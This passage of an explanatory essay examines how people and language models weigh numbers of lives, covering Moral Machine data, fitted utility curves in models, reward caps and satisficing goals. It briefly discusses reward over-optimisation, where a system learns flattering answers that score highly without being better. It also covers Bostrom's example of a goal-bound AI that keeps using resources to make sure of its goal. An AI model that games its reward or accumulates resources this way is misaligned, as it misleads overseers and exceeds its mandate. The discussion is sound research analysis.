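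Noothigattu and colleagues accept that some visitors to the Moral Machine answered inconsistently, but expect much of this noise to cancel out when the system combines its models of individual visitors. Random errors cancel out if the system only needs to know which option most people prefer, but they make the preference look weaker. If 90 per cent of judges prefer the town and every judge gives the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time, only 82 per cent of answers favour the town. The Bradley–Terry formula then infers a gap in value of 1.5 instead of 2.2. Inconsistent answers can therefore make a value function look flatter than any of the judges' own.

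Researchers can correct for this by asking the same questions twice. If each answer is independently wrong with probability *f*, a judge's two answers differ with probability 2*f*(1 − *f*). When 18 per cent of answers change, *f* is 10 per cent. But the correction fails if something affects all the judges at once. After a week of news about a flooded town, many judges might give more weight to large disasters, and averaging a million answers from that week would not remove the effect.

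### Human actors, robots and programmers

Researchers must also decide whose conduct people will judge. They could ask what a human coordinator should do in a flood, what a rescue system should do, or how engineers should program it. *The Alignment Target Problem* (Chen and Xie, 2026) tested whether this choice matters by asking 1,002 US adults about a runaway mine train. The train would kill the four miners on board unless it was diverted onto a side track, where it would kill one other miner. Each participant judged one of four versions of the scenario.

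| Whose conduct participants judged | Diverting the train is permissible | The train should be diverted |
|---|---|---|
| A repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| A robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| A robot that the company's engineers had programmed | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers who programmed the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

People judged the repairman and the robot in much the same way, but were less willing to accept the sacrifice when the story mentioned the engineers. The clearest difference was between the robot and the engineers on what they should do (13.4 percentage points, *p* = 0.001). The evidence that people hold programmers to a stricter standard than human actors is weaker. Acceptance was about 8 points lower for the engineers than for the repairman on both questions (*p* = 0.050 and 0.058).

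Chen and Xie suggest two explanations. People may find programming a robot worse than making a single decision because it turns a tragic exception into a standing policy. They may also object to giving a machine such a decision at all. Neither explanation implies that additional lives matter less. Every participant compared four deaths with one, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have accepted the programming if it had saved 400.

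Designers should decide what to ask people before collecting their judgements. If the system will apply a rule thousands of times, people should know that when they judge it. Otherwise, they may approve of an action in a single case but object when they learn that engineers have made it a policy.

### Separate domains

One could let conflicting values each govern a different domain instead of combining them. Under one such proposal for the distant future, people whose values respond weakly to scale would decide what happens on Earth, and people whose values keep rising with scale would decide what happens in the rest of the universe.

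Both sides could do well under this arrangement. Suppose one person values a flourishing population of *N* people at 1 − e^(−*N*/*K*), where *K* is one billion. Ten billion people on Earth already give a value of 0.99995 out of a maximum of 1, so half the galaxies in the universe would add almost nothing. Someone with a linear value function would want those galaxies very much and would lose only a tiny part of the total by giving up Earth. Dividing every place equally between the two would be worse for both.

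The two sides would also need an agreement about risk. The linear side would accept a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of doubling the size of a flourishing civilisation and a 40 per cent chance of destroying everything, including Earth, because the expected size is 1.2 times the current one. The other side would expect to lose almost 40 per cent of what it values. The linear side would therefore have to promise not to take gambles that endanger Earth, and someone would have to enforce the promise for a very long time.

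A critic might compare the deal to buying land cheaply from villagers who do not know that a drought is coming. People who undervalue large numbers only because they cannot grasp them may give away almost everything and later regret it. Defenders reply that the villagers are ignorant of a fact, whereas some people's values give little extra weight to larger numbers. Experiments partly support the critic, since people respond more strongly to numbers when they see two cases side by side. People would need a chance to make those comparisons and change their minds before agreeing to such a division.

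It is also unclear who would belong to which side, because the same person's answers may fit either one, depending on how researchers ask. Someone who wants only a modest number of good lives on Earth may still care a great deal about suffering anywhere, and control of Earth would not satisfy that person.

In the flood, the village and the town need the same boats, so the two sides cannot each have their own domain. A larger rescue service could reserve a few boats for protecting small communities and use the rest to save as many people as possible. Someone would still have to decide how many to reserve, and the judges would disagree about that too.

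## How trained systems value numbers of people

Researchers can ask a language model to choose between outcomes and fit a value function to its answers, much as they do with human judges. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Utility Engineering* for a wide range of outcomes, including different numbers of lives. The fitted value often rose with the logarithm of the number.

### Forced choices between outcomes

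In each prompt, the researchers described two outcomes, such as receiving a kayak and a 10 per cent fall in global poverty, and asked which state of the world the model would prefer. They told it to answer only "A" or "B". The main experiments covered 500 outcomes and 23 models. In most of them, the researchers asked each question ten times and also swapped the order of the options, because a model with little preference between two options often picks the same letter whichever comes first. Averaging over both orders counts those answers as an even split.

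They then fitted Thurstone's model, allowing the size of the errors to differ between outcomes. Larger models chose more consistently. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of random triples of outcomes formed a cycle.

To study quantities, the researchers used outcomes of the form "*N* units of *X*", where *X* might be lives in a particular country or years of healthy life for a particular person. For each good they fitted the curve

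*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*.

The slope *a* measures how strongly utility responds to the number of units, and *b* is the utility of a single unit. The curve often fit the data very closely. The researchers dropped goods with a poor fit from the analysis, and so from their published comparisons.

### What the curve implies

On this curve, every tenfold increase in the number of people saved adds the same value, *a* ln 10, or about 2.3*a*. Going from 1 life to 10 therefore counts as much as going from one million to ten million, although the first increase is nine people and the second is nine million. If a model also maximised expected utility, it would be indifferent between saving 100 people for certain and an even chance of saving 1 or 10,000, even though the gamble saves about 5,000 people on average. The two options have the same expected utility because ln 100 lies halfway between ln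 1 and ln 10,000.

A logarithmic curve alone does not show that a model would choose according to that curve under risk, since choices that depend only on the ratio of two numbers produce a logarithm whatever the underlying values are. The quantities in the prompts can also make the curve look logarithmic. Suppose a model counts lives linearly, never makes a mistake, and sees options with 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 lives. Its choices reveal only the order of the options. A fit that spaces them about equally will look logarithmic because the researcher chose numbers that rise by a factor of ten.

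Mazeika and colleagues inferred the utility of lotteries from a model's choices and compared it with the average utility of each lottery's possible outcomes. The two were closer in larger models. If the same held for lotteries over numbers of lives, it would be good evidence that the curvature reflects how the model trades off outcomes and not just how it tells numbers apart.

The wording of the question may also flatten the curve. The options were described in the prompt as "observations about the state of the world", and the question was about the state they implied. News that rescuers have saved 10,000 people suggests a much larger disaster than news that they have saved ten. A model that accounted for this might rate the first only slightly higher, even if it valued every rescue highly.

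### When an exchange rate is constant

Mazeika and colleagues used the curves to calculate how many units of one good equal a given amount of another. If *N*₁ units of the first good are as valuable as *N*₂ units of the second, then *a*₁ ln *N*₁ + *b*₁ = *a*₂ ln *N*₂ + *b*₂, and so

*N*₂ = e^((*b*₁ − *b*₂)/*a*₂) × *N*₁^(*a*₁/*a*₂).

The rate *N*₂/*N*₁ is the same at every quantity only if the slopes match. The table shows the rate when the slopes are 1 and 0.8 and *b* is the same for both goods.

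| Units of the first good | Equally valuable number of the second | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 316 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | about 5,600 | 5.6 |
| 1,000,000 | about 32 million | 32 |

These goods would seem equally valuable if compared one unit at a time, but comparing them by the million would show a large bias.

The best-known result from the study is that GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. The researchers also report a rate of about ten Christian lives for one atheist life, and that GPT-4o ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Such a rate holds for any number of lives only if the two slopes are equal. If they differ, the rate might be ten for a single life and different for a thousand.

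Even with equal slopes, a rate of ten is easy to misread. It means that changing the country matters as much as multiplying the number of lives by ten, which could be a lot or very little. Suppose every error has a standard deviation of 1 and both slopes are 0.1. A gap of 0.23 between the two values of *b* then gives a rate of ten, because e^(0.23/0.1) is about 10. This model would pick one Japanese life over one American life 56 per cent of the time, and would pick ten American lives over one American life equally often. With slopes of 1, the same rate needs a gap of 2.3, and both figures rise to 95 per cent.

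A weak response to numbers can therefore turn a mild preference between countries into an extreme exchange rate. It also makes the rate sensitive to small errors. With a slope of 0.1, an error of 0.1 in one value of *b* multiplies or divides the rate by 2.7. The preference is still unfair, since a fair system would have no gap between countries. But a developer who wanted to correct it would need to know whether the model gives too much weight to nationality, too little to numbers, or both.

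A third reading is possible if the slopes match. The model may count lives linearly but give each Japanese life ten times the weight of an American one, with errors proportional to the numbers involved. The fitted curves would then be ln *N* + ln 10 for Japan and ln *N* for the United States. The rate would be ten however many lives were involved, so the bias would apply in full to the largest disasters.

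### Whether the numbers survive a change of question

Mazeika and colleagues checked their results by translating the questions into six other languages, adding typing errors, relabelling the options, rephrasing the questions and placing them after long passages of unrelated code. Utilities from the different versions correlated strongly in both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. A strong correlation across many outcomes shows that the overall ranking is stable, but the correlation can stay strong despite small shifts in *b* that would change an exchange rate a great deal.

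Every version was a forced choice between two options. The researchers mention that GPT-4o may deny preferring one country's people when asked directly, so its answer can depend on the kind of question. Ford and colleagues found similar conflicts between answers about flights, apartments and hotel rooms, especially between questions about a single item and questions about a pair. If judgements about lives conflict in the same way, a value function fitted to forced choices will not predict a model's ratings of single disasters.

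### From stated preferences to behaviour

A model may rank outcomes consistently without acting on the ranking. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first repeated the forced-choice method with seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. Three of their four sets of outcomes concerned numbers of lives saved, by religion, nationality or animal species, and the fourth contained policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94 per cent of the choices left out of the fit. A model that ranked outcomes by nationality and ignored the numbers would be just as predictable, so this accuracy does not by itself show that utility rises with the number saved.

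The researchers then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations. They told the model that if its work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. The outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. A panel of other language models judged the two pieces of work blind.

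| What the researchers compared | Share of wins for the first version |
|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked high, against one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| Urgent request for effort, against none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause, against no cause | 40.5% |

The first figure is indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable benefit. The other rows show that the models could write better or worse and that the judges could tell the difference. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence that a model's preferences affect its behaviour in other contexts.

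That conclusion goes slightly beyond the experiment. Developers train these models to do good work for whoever asks, so a model may put the same effort into any acceptable cause and still favour the outcomes it ranks highly when it has to choose between them. The effort it puts into an essay is therefore a poor guide to where it would send the boats in a rescue system. Zhou and Ackerman themselves describe work by Slama and colleagues, also from 2026, in which models' advice about donations followed their preferences, while the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, and the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

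Advising on donations resembles disaster relief much more than writing essays does. Researchers could learn more by giving a model a fixed budget and several emergencies, letting it plan in its own words, and checking whether its allocations follow the curve they fitted to its forced choices.

### Dilemmas shown as images

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, tested whether models respond to numbers the same way when they see a dilemma as when they read it. In each dilemma, the model could save one group by sacrificing another. The ratio of lives saved to lives lost ranged from 1:10 to 10:1. Models received the dilemma as a short text, as their own written description of a picture, or as the picture itself, which looked like a scene from a computer game and included the dilemma's text.

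Given text, most of the six models acted more often as the ratio improved. Llama 3.2 90B acted about 10 per cent of the time at the worst ratio and 60 per cent at the best. Given pictures, it acted between 30 and 35 per cent of the time at every ratio. If the probability of acting is modelled as a logistic function of *k* times the logarithm of the ratio, *k* is about 0.56 for text and at most 0.05 for pictures. A researcher who fitted a value function to this model's answers would conclude that it was nearly indifferent to numbers of lives if the answers were about pictures, but not if they were about text.

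The models read the text inside the pictures almost perfectly, so they did not simply miss the numbers. They responded similarly to written descriptions and to the short text, which suggests that extra detail was not the cause either. LLaVA 1.6 34B changed most, acting about a tenth of the time with text but almost always with pictures, whatever the ratio. Gemini 2.5 Flash responded to numbers more consistently across formats, and the larger of two Qwen models did better than the smaller, so developers can probably reduce the problem.

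The result is reminiscent of Kahneman's view that a mental picture drove the answers in the bird study. Yang and colleagues compare it to fast, intuitive thinking in people, but similar answers are weak evidence of a similar process. The experiment also tested ratios only up to ten to one, so it does not show how these models would compare 100 deaths with 10,000.

A rescue system that works from drone footage should be tested on footage. The system could also first turn the footage into a written list of places and the number of people at risk in each, since the models in the experiment responded better to text.

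### Agreement with human choices

Larger models tend to match people's choices in the Moral Machine more closely. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, gave up to 10,000 of its dilemmas to 75 versions of language models, with between 0.27 billion and about a trillion parameters. For each model he estimated how strongly nine factors, including age, species and the number of characters, affected its choices. He then measured the distance *D* between these nine effects and the human averages, and found that it fell with model size *S* roughly as

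*D* ∝ *S*^(−0.10).

A model ten times as large is about 21 per cent closer to the human averages, and one a thousand times as large is about half as far from them. Size explains only about half of the variation. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer, particularly among the smaller models.

The distance combines all nine factors, so a model could move closer to people by copying their preference for the young while its response to numbers stayed the same. A smaller distance is also not always an improvement. People do not spare the larger group every time, so a model that did would be further from them on that factor. If designers regard people's weak response to numbers as a mistake, they should want a model to differ from the average visitor on this factor.

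### Numbing and identifiable victims

Vivid descriptions of suffering affect models, but apparently in different proportions from people. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) altered dilemmas in which someone could break a moral rule to prevent harm. One version spelled out the good consequences of breaking the rule, another described the victims' distress, and a third made the victims relatives or friends. Nearly all of the 22 models became more willing to break the rule, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points.

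Most models responded most to the explicit consequences, though some, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, responded most to the emotional or personal details. In a survey of 132 people, consequences produced a shift of 8 points, less than distress (11) or relatives and friends (12). Models that respond most to consequences may be less prone than people to favour a single child in a photograph over a larger group, but the study cannot confirm this because the researchers deliberately kept the number of people in each dilemma the same.

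Researchers could test compassion fade directly by asking a model how much to give to one child, two children or eight, with and without names. This is easier to do well with a model than with people because each conversation can start afresh. The same model can judge each case with no memory of the others, and then judge the cases side by side. The difference between its separate and side-by-side answers would measure the effect of joint evaluation without comparing different groups of judges.

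Researchers would need new scenarios, though, because the original experiments are famous, and a model trained on descriptions of them may recognise the test and give the answer recommended in the literature. Researchers should also report the size of the response, since a positive response can still be very weak, as it can in a scope test.

### Where a curve comes from

A logarithmic response could come from the way people write about disasters, annotators' preferences, the way a model represents numbers, or the researcher's choice of questions. The shape of the fitted curve is not enough to tell which. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models have more similar utilities, and they offer the plausible hypothesis that overlapping training text is the reason. The models they list are chat models, which were trained further after learning from text, so comparing them cannot separate the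 effects of the two stages.

Models may also pick up human biases from text that describes them. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, gave GPT-4o and a Qwen model the abstracts of three reviews about loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. The reviews' estimates ranged from losses counting almost twice as much as gains to hardly any difference. The models' choices between lotteries followed the review they had read, although the text presented loss aversion as a bias. By analogy, a model that has read hundreds of papers on psychic numbing might learn to imitate it.

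The experiment shows how models use a text in the prompt, not what they learn in training. The prompt also told them to answer using only the information provided, so they probably imitated the text partly because they were instructed to. Testing the same model before and after each stage of training would give better evidence, as would training several copies on judgements that follow known curves and checking which curves reappear. In the second experiment, the researcher knows what the judges valued and can see how much of it the reward model and the final system preserve.

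### Two kinds of ceiling

Developers sometimes flatten rewards for reasons unrelated to the value of lives. A reward model only approximates what people want, and a system trained against it for long enough learns to produce responses that score extremely well without being any better, a problem known as over-optimisation. Suppose a clear assessment of a rescue plan scores 4, and a longer version full of flattery scores 9. If the developer caps rewards at 5, the flattery gains 1 point instead of 5, so training reinforces it less.

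This ceiling reflects distrust of very high scores. A ceiling on the moral value of victims means that further deaths past that point stop mattering, which is a far stronger claim. One can accept the first ceiling and reject the second, provided the first applies only to the quality of the text.

A cap meant to prevent flattery can easily limit the value of lives by accident. For example, a developer might give one point for every 100 people saved and then apply the usual cap of 5 to the total, so that survivors after the first 500 add nothing. Saving the village's 100 people scores 1. Saving the town's 10,000 should score 100 but scores only 5, so a 5 per cent chance of saving the town is worth 0.25 instead of 5, and the system sends the boats to the village.

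### Concave rewards

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, studied a gentler alternative to a cap. Developers often train with several rewards, for instance one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, and simply add them up. A very helpful answer can then make up for being dangerous. The researchers transform a reward *r* before adding it to the others:

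- If *r* is above a threshold *τ*, it becomes *u*(*r* − *τ* + 1), where *u*(*C*) = (*C*^(1−*γ*) − 1) / (1 − *γ*), or ln *C* when *γ* is 1.
- If *r* is at or below the threshold, it becomes *β*(*r* − *τ*).

Economists use the function *u* to describe people who dislike risk. A larger *γ* makes further gains above the threshold count for less, and a larger *β* makes shortfalls below it count for more. With *γ* = 0 and *β* = 1, the formula only shifts the reward by a constant.

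The best settings in the researchers' search were *τ* = 0, *γ* = 1 and *β* = 2, which they applied only to harmlessness. A positive score *r* therefore became ln(1 + *r*), and a negative score counted double.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Plain sum | Sum after the transformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful but harmful | 3 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| Moderately helpful and harmless | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.69 |

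Both answers have the same plain sum, but the harmless one scores higher after the transformation. Transformed values have no upper limit because the logarithm keeps rising. A *γ* above 1 would cap them at 1/(*γ* − 1).

The researchers trained Gemma 2B, a small model, with and without the transformation, and used a larger model to compare the two versions. Excluding ties, the version trained with the transformation was judged more harmless in 75 per cent of comparisons and more helpful in 52 per cent. The reported averages imply that more than half of the harmlessness comparisons were ties, so that version won about a third of all harmlessness comparisons and lost about a ninth.

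Most of this benefit seems to come from the double penalty on bad answers rather than from the logarithm, which flattens the reward for good ones. When the researchers removed the logarithm and kept the penalty, harmlessness fell slightly and helpfulness rose slightly. When they removed the penalty and kept the logarithm, helpfulness dropped severely because the model began to avoid answering.

The method offers even less support for letting the value of saving more lives level off. It assumes that an answer is good enough once it passes some threshold. That is reasonable for harmlessness, but it is hard to name a number of survivors that is good enough when other people still need rescuing.

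### Goals that can be satisfied

Some proposals go further and give a system goals that it can complete, so that it has no reason to keep acquiring resources afterwards. A simple version assigns a target *T* and the value

*V*(*N*) = min(*N*, *T*) / *T*.

Value rises in a straight line up to the target and then stays flat. This suits tasks such as fuelling twelve boats, where a thirteenth tank of fuel would be no use.

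A system with a fixed target may not stop once it has met it. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom points out that an AI with the goal of making a million paperclips could never be quite certain that it had succeeded, and might go on using resources to make sure. If a system assigns a 99.9 per cent probability to having met its target, it can gain only the remaining 0.1 per cent of the value, but it will use any amount of resources to do so. A penalty for further action helps. If meeting the target is worth 1 and further checking carries a penalty of 0.01, the system stops, because checking can gain it at most 0.001.

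Targets are dangerous when the units are people, because a system with a target of 100 survivors has no reason to save anyone else once it has saved 100. It would value saving a village of 100 people as much as saving a whole town. A designer can avoid this by making value linear in the number of people saved and ending the task when nobody remains in danger. Value then has a maximum only because the number of people at risk is finite. The designer should not use the percentage of people saved instead, since the system would then prefer saving everyone in a village to saving half of a town.

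Designers can also let a system count every life in full but keep it from seizing resources by limiting its authority, as with the national budget.

### A simulated citizen assembly

Mazeika and colleagues also tried to replace a model's preferences with those of a representative group. In a real citizen assembly, organisers choose members of the public by lot, and the members discuss a question before they decide. The researchers simulated such an assembly with Llama 3.3 70B. They gave it profiles based on US census data, with details such as age, occupation and income plus a randomly assigned political party, and asked it to answer as the person described would. Six simulated citizens voted on each pair of outcomes.

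They then trained a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to choose each option as often as the simulated citizens had. If *p* is the share of citizens who chose option A, the training minimised

−*p* ln *P*(A) − (1 − *p*) ln *P*(B),

where *P* is the smaller model's probability of giving each answer. A second term kept the model's internal activity on ordinary text close to what it had been, so that it would not lose its other abilities.

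The model's agreement with the majority of the simulated citizens rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent on 2,550 questions kept out of training. Its political preferences also became less one-sided. In open questions, it named the option with the highest fitted utility 30.0 per cent of the time, down from 36.6.

This shows that a fairly simple method can change the choices a model makes. It is weak evidence of what the public wants, because no real assembly judged anything. The simulated citizens also voted without discussing the questions, although discussion is the main reason for holding an assembly. All were Democrats or Republicans, in equal proportions on average, which leaves out the many Americans who are neither. Six votes is also a small sample. If 60 per cent of simulated citizens would favour an option, six of them will give it a majority only 54 per cent of the time and split evenly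 28 per cent of the time.

All the votes came from one language model, so any weakness in how it responds to numbers of people could pass to the smaller model and look like public approval. Unanimous votes would also show the smaller model only which of two rescues is better, not by how much.

A real assembly could do better on this point. Its members could state how many people a risky operation would have to save to justify giving up a guaranteed rescue of 100, see what their answers implied for larger disasters, and revise the answers after discussion.
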